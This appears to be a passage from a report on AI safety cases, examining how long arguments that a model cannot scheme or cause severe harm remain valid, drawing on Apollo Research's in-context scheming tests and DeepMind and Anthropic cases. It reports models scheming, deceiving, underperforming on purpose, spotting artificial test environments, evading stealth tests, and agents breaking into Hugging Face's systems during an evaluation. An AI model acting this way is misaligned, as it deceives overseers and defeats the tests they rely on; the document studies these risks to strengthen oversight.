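A validity period is the time for which a developer will defend a claim without new tests. A retest trigger is an event that requires new tests before that time is up. The reviewers' examples are an update to the model, a jump in its capabilities, a change in where or how people use it, and new information about threats. They also want the developer to specify which model versions, deployment contexts and capability levels the claim covers. The version matters because developers keep updating models between major releases, and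 test results for one version don't guarantee anything about the next.

Barrett and colleagues illustrate this with their fictional robotics company. The claim lasts three months and applies only to a specific model version, scaffold and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can still propose code but can't merge it into the product until the new configuration passes the tests. The company therefore keeps the claim up to date during the three months instead of assuming that the agent stays the same. Barrett and colleagues compare this with the duties that the safety standards ISO 26262 and UL 4600 impose when somebody modifies a system.

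A list of triggers won't include every relevant change. For example, someone outside the company might discover a better way to prompt the model, which would change what it can do without changing its configuration. A fixed end date limits how long such a change can go unnoticed.

A false inability claim can also lead to harm after the company stops relying on it. Suppose the company tests its agent at the start of each quarter, and a change in the second week gives the agent the missing ability, but nobody registers the change as an update. The claim is then false for about eleven weeks while the agent keeps working, and some of the code it writes in that time goes into robots that customers will use for years. Barrett and colleagues count harm over the whole lifetime of those products. If the agent fails the next test, the company therefore has to suspend it and recheck everything it has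 written since it last passed.

Retesting helps only if the tests can still detect the ability. The reviewers point out that tests of stealth stop working once a model is stealthy enough to defeat them. They found no argument in the DeepMind case that this had not already happened, and no plan for detecting it. Five clean results could mean that the model still lacks stealth, or that it acquired enough stealth before the fifth test to appear harmless. It would be safer to base some triggers on ordinary skills such as programming and planning, because a model that hid those would do noticeably worse at its work.

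### Four months and immediate successors

The DeepMind case was meant to cover Gemini 2.5 Pro and its "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers object that this boundary is "informal and not tied to measurable criteria". They say the model card relies on a similar assumption, that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular tests will not reach the dangerous level.

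In 2024, Balesni and colleagues wrote that the best public agents could generally complete tasks that take a person up to 30 minutes, and they expected leading developers to have agents that could complete six- to eight-hour tasks by early 2026. By a rough calculation, that forecast is a 12- to 16-fold increase in about 16 months, or a doubling every four to four and a half months. At that rate, a model's successor released four months later could complete tasks about twice as long, and one released a year later, tasks six to eight times as long.

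Task length isn't a measure of stealth, but the comparison suggests that a claim about successors should last on the order of four months, and that a year would be much too long. Balesni and colleagues make a one-year claim in their fictional example, but it covers a single agent, and they state the assumption that its capabilities will not increase much during deployment.

Whether four months is short enough depends on how the ability grows, and even smooth growth can be misleading. Suppose a model solves 5% of a set of tasks, the developer considers 50% dangerous, and the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) double every month. The score rises to about 10% after one month, 46% after four and 63% after five. A developer who extrapolated the first month's gain in a straight line would expect 23% after four months and think there was plenty of time left.

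The developer can draw a trend line only if some model sometimes succeeds. Gemini 2.5 Pro never succeeded on eight of the eleven situational awareness tests, and the developer cannot tell from a score of zero how fast models are approaching success. The next model might also score zero, or it might pass.

Nine of the eleven tests overlap, which makes a sudden rise in scores more likely. If a successor became good at noticing when it must change a configuration file, most of its scores could rise together, and the developer would see what looked like a leap in situational awareness when only one skill had improved. Some jumps may be real, however. Balesni and colleagues read the research as suggesting that some abilities emerge abruptly even when researchers choose their measurements carefully.

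No fixed expiry period can rule out a sudden gain in capability, but a developer can estimate how much doubt that possibility adds. If the developer releases a new version every month, and each has a 2% chance of suddenly acquiring the ability, there is about an 8% chance that at least one of four versions will have it (1 − 0.98⁴). The developer has to add this to the doubt that remained after testing the original model. It could avoid most of the added doubt by testing every version.

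The phrase "immediate successors" also leaves open how different the next model is. A company could train a far larger model within four months, or release one in the fifth month that is almost identical to the last. Balesni and colleagues recommend testing models at regular intervals of general capability to catch sandbagging, and this would help here too. They suggest measuring the intervals by effective compute, for example, which is the computing power used in training adjusted for improvements in method. If a new design does better than its computing power predicts, they would test extra models of intermediate strength. A developer could end the claim after four months or after a set increase in effective compute, whichever comes first.

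### Scheming reasoning since 2024

An inability argument can be close to expiring when it is published. Balesni and colleagues proposed arguing that a model cannot scheme if tests show that it lacks scheming reasoning. In the same paper, they judged that leading models were "on the verge" of acquiring this capability, though only in a form that people could easily oversee if they made the effort.

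In December 2024, Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research published a set of tests for in-context scheming, which is scheming towards a goal that the model has, or receives, while it works on a task. Each test puts a model in a simulated situation where scheming would be useful. Apollo later used the tests to compare newer models with older ones in Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, a 2025 follow-up that describes three settings:

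- With a strong nudge, the model receives a goal and an instruction that nothing else matters.
- With no nudge, it receives only the goal.
- With no goal, it receives neither. Apollo used this setting only for a test of sandbagging, in which a high score would lead to training that removes the model's ability.

Apollo's tests were originally meant to measure capability. A strong nudge was supposed to override the model's inclinations, so that its behaviour would show only whether it could recognise scheming as a useful strategy. Apollo treats any rate of scheming above zero as proof that a model can do basic scheming reasoning. In the 2024 tests, several models underperformed on purpose even when given no goal, which was enough to rebut the premise that those models lacked the capability.

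The follow-up compared newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with a 2024 model from each company. More capable models schemed more often on average, both with and without the nudge, but the results varied widely, and on some tests a more capable model schemed significantly less than the older one. Apollo also found that the newer models were more proactive and thorough.

The tests support the claim that a model can do basic scheming reasoning, but the averages don't show that the newer models were better at scheming. Apollo Research warns that a model that schemes in 70% of runs isn't necessarily more capable of it than one that schemes in 30%, because the second may be just as capable but less willing.

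A comparison of two versions of Claude Opus 4 illustrates the problem. Anthropic gave Apollo access to an early version and allowed it to publish the results alongside those for the released model. Across seven tests, the released version compared with the early one as follows:

| Setting | Tests with less scheming | Tests with more scheming | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong nudge | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
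| No nudge or no goal | 5 | 1 | Roughly halved |

The most natural explanation is that the released model was less inclined to scheme but still able to. If it had lost the ability, it should have schemed less than the early version even with the strong nudge. Without the nudge, it showed no measurable scheming on four tests, although the early version had schemed on almost all of them. A tester who saw only those four results might have concluded that the model couldn't scheme.

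Apollo also had to revise its test scenarios because newer models noticed implausible file sizes and dates in the simulations. It expects models to recognize such simple environments as artificial increasingly often, which would make a low rate of scheming harder to interpret.

### From "cannot scheme" to "cannot do severe harm"

Once a model has schemed in a test, its developer can no longer argue that P(can scheme) is low. Evidence of inability can then lower only the third factor in the product, the probability that scheming leads to an unacceptable outcome. For example, Apollo judged the early version of Opus 4 "not sufficiently capable of causing catastrophic harms" in the runs where it schemed, but still advised Anthropic against deploying it because it schemed and deceived so often.

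The DeepMind case, from the same month as Opus 4's release, already relied on a claim of the second kind. Its threshold was top human-level stealth, so a model could scheme badly and still fall below it. Apollo also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its account implies that the model schemed at a high rate when given the strong nudge. That result would have refuted the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not scheme, but it is compatible with the claim that the model could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm.

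The newer claim is more believable, but it is harder to support. Apollo's main published reason for thinking Opus 4's attempts would fail is that they contained mistakes. Apollo said the most elaborate plan would probably have failed even in the simulation, partly because the model had set up one of its scripts incorrectly. Such an error is good evidence about that attempt but weak evidence about the next model, because developers work hard to eliminate programming errors. Apollo also says that even a high rate on every test would leave it unclear whether a model could scheme catastrophically in a real deployment.

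Apollo had not known how Anthropic trained the model or what precautions the company planned, and it remained unsure whether advising against deployment had been too cautious. In hindsight, it would have recommended investigating the source of the scheming and training the model further before deployment.

Apollo said that, as models improved, it was shifting the focus of its scheming tests towards propensity and moving away from trying to separate propensity from capability. It still considers the separation useful for abilities such as sabotage and AI research. A harm inability argument has to rule out those abilities, so it will also expire as developers build models that are better at programming and research.

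### What developers can still claim

In 2024, Balesni and colleagues observed that developers relied mainly on inability arguments to show that their models could not cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from the same period, also relies mainly on inability, supported by assumptions about oversight.

For Claude Opus 4, inability could only supplement other arguments for safety. Apollo's judgement about catastrophic harm was reassuring, but the released version's lower rate of scheming is evidence about the model's inclinations rather than its abilities. Anthropic has since published reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, and METR has reviewed some of them, including the Claude Opus 4.6 report in March 2026. These reports can draw on evidence about a model's abilities, its goals and the precautions around it.

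In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues doubted that inability arguments would remain viable for the most capable models. They cited the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents displayed in July, when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. One incident can't establish what every advanced model can do, but a developer arguing that a comparable model lacks these abilities would now have to explain why it differs from OpenAI's agents.

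Customers have little to replace the old argument with. An alignment argument that held in any deployment would serve them as well as a genuine inability argument, but Barrett and colleagues knew of none. They conclude that companies building products on these models have to develop their own safety cases, though they found this difficult to do even for a fictional company.

Inability arguments remain more plausible for weaker models. In the fictional example by Balesni and colleagues, the AI company cannot show that its new agent is unable to scheme, but it trusts an older, less capable model that could not scheme visibly when tested. The argument for such a model also takes longer to expire. If nobody retrains the model, it can become more capable only through better prompts, tools or other changes to its setup, and testers have had longer to try these. The company would need a new argument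 if it later replaced this model with a newer one that did the job better.
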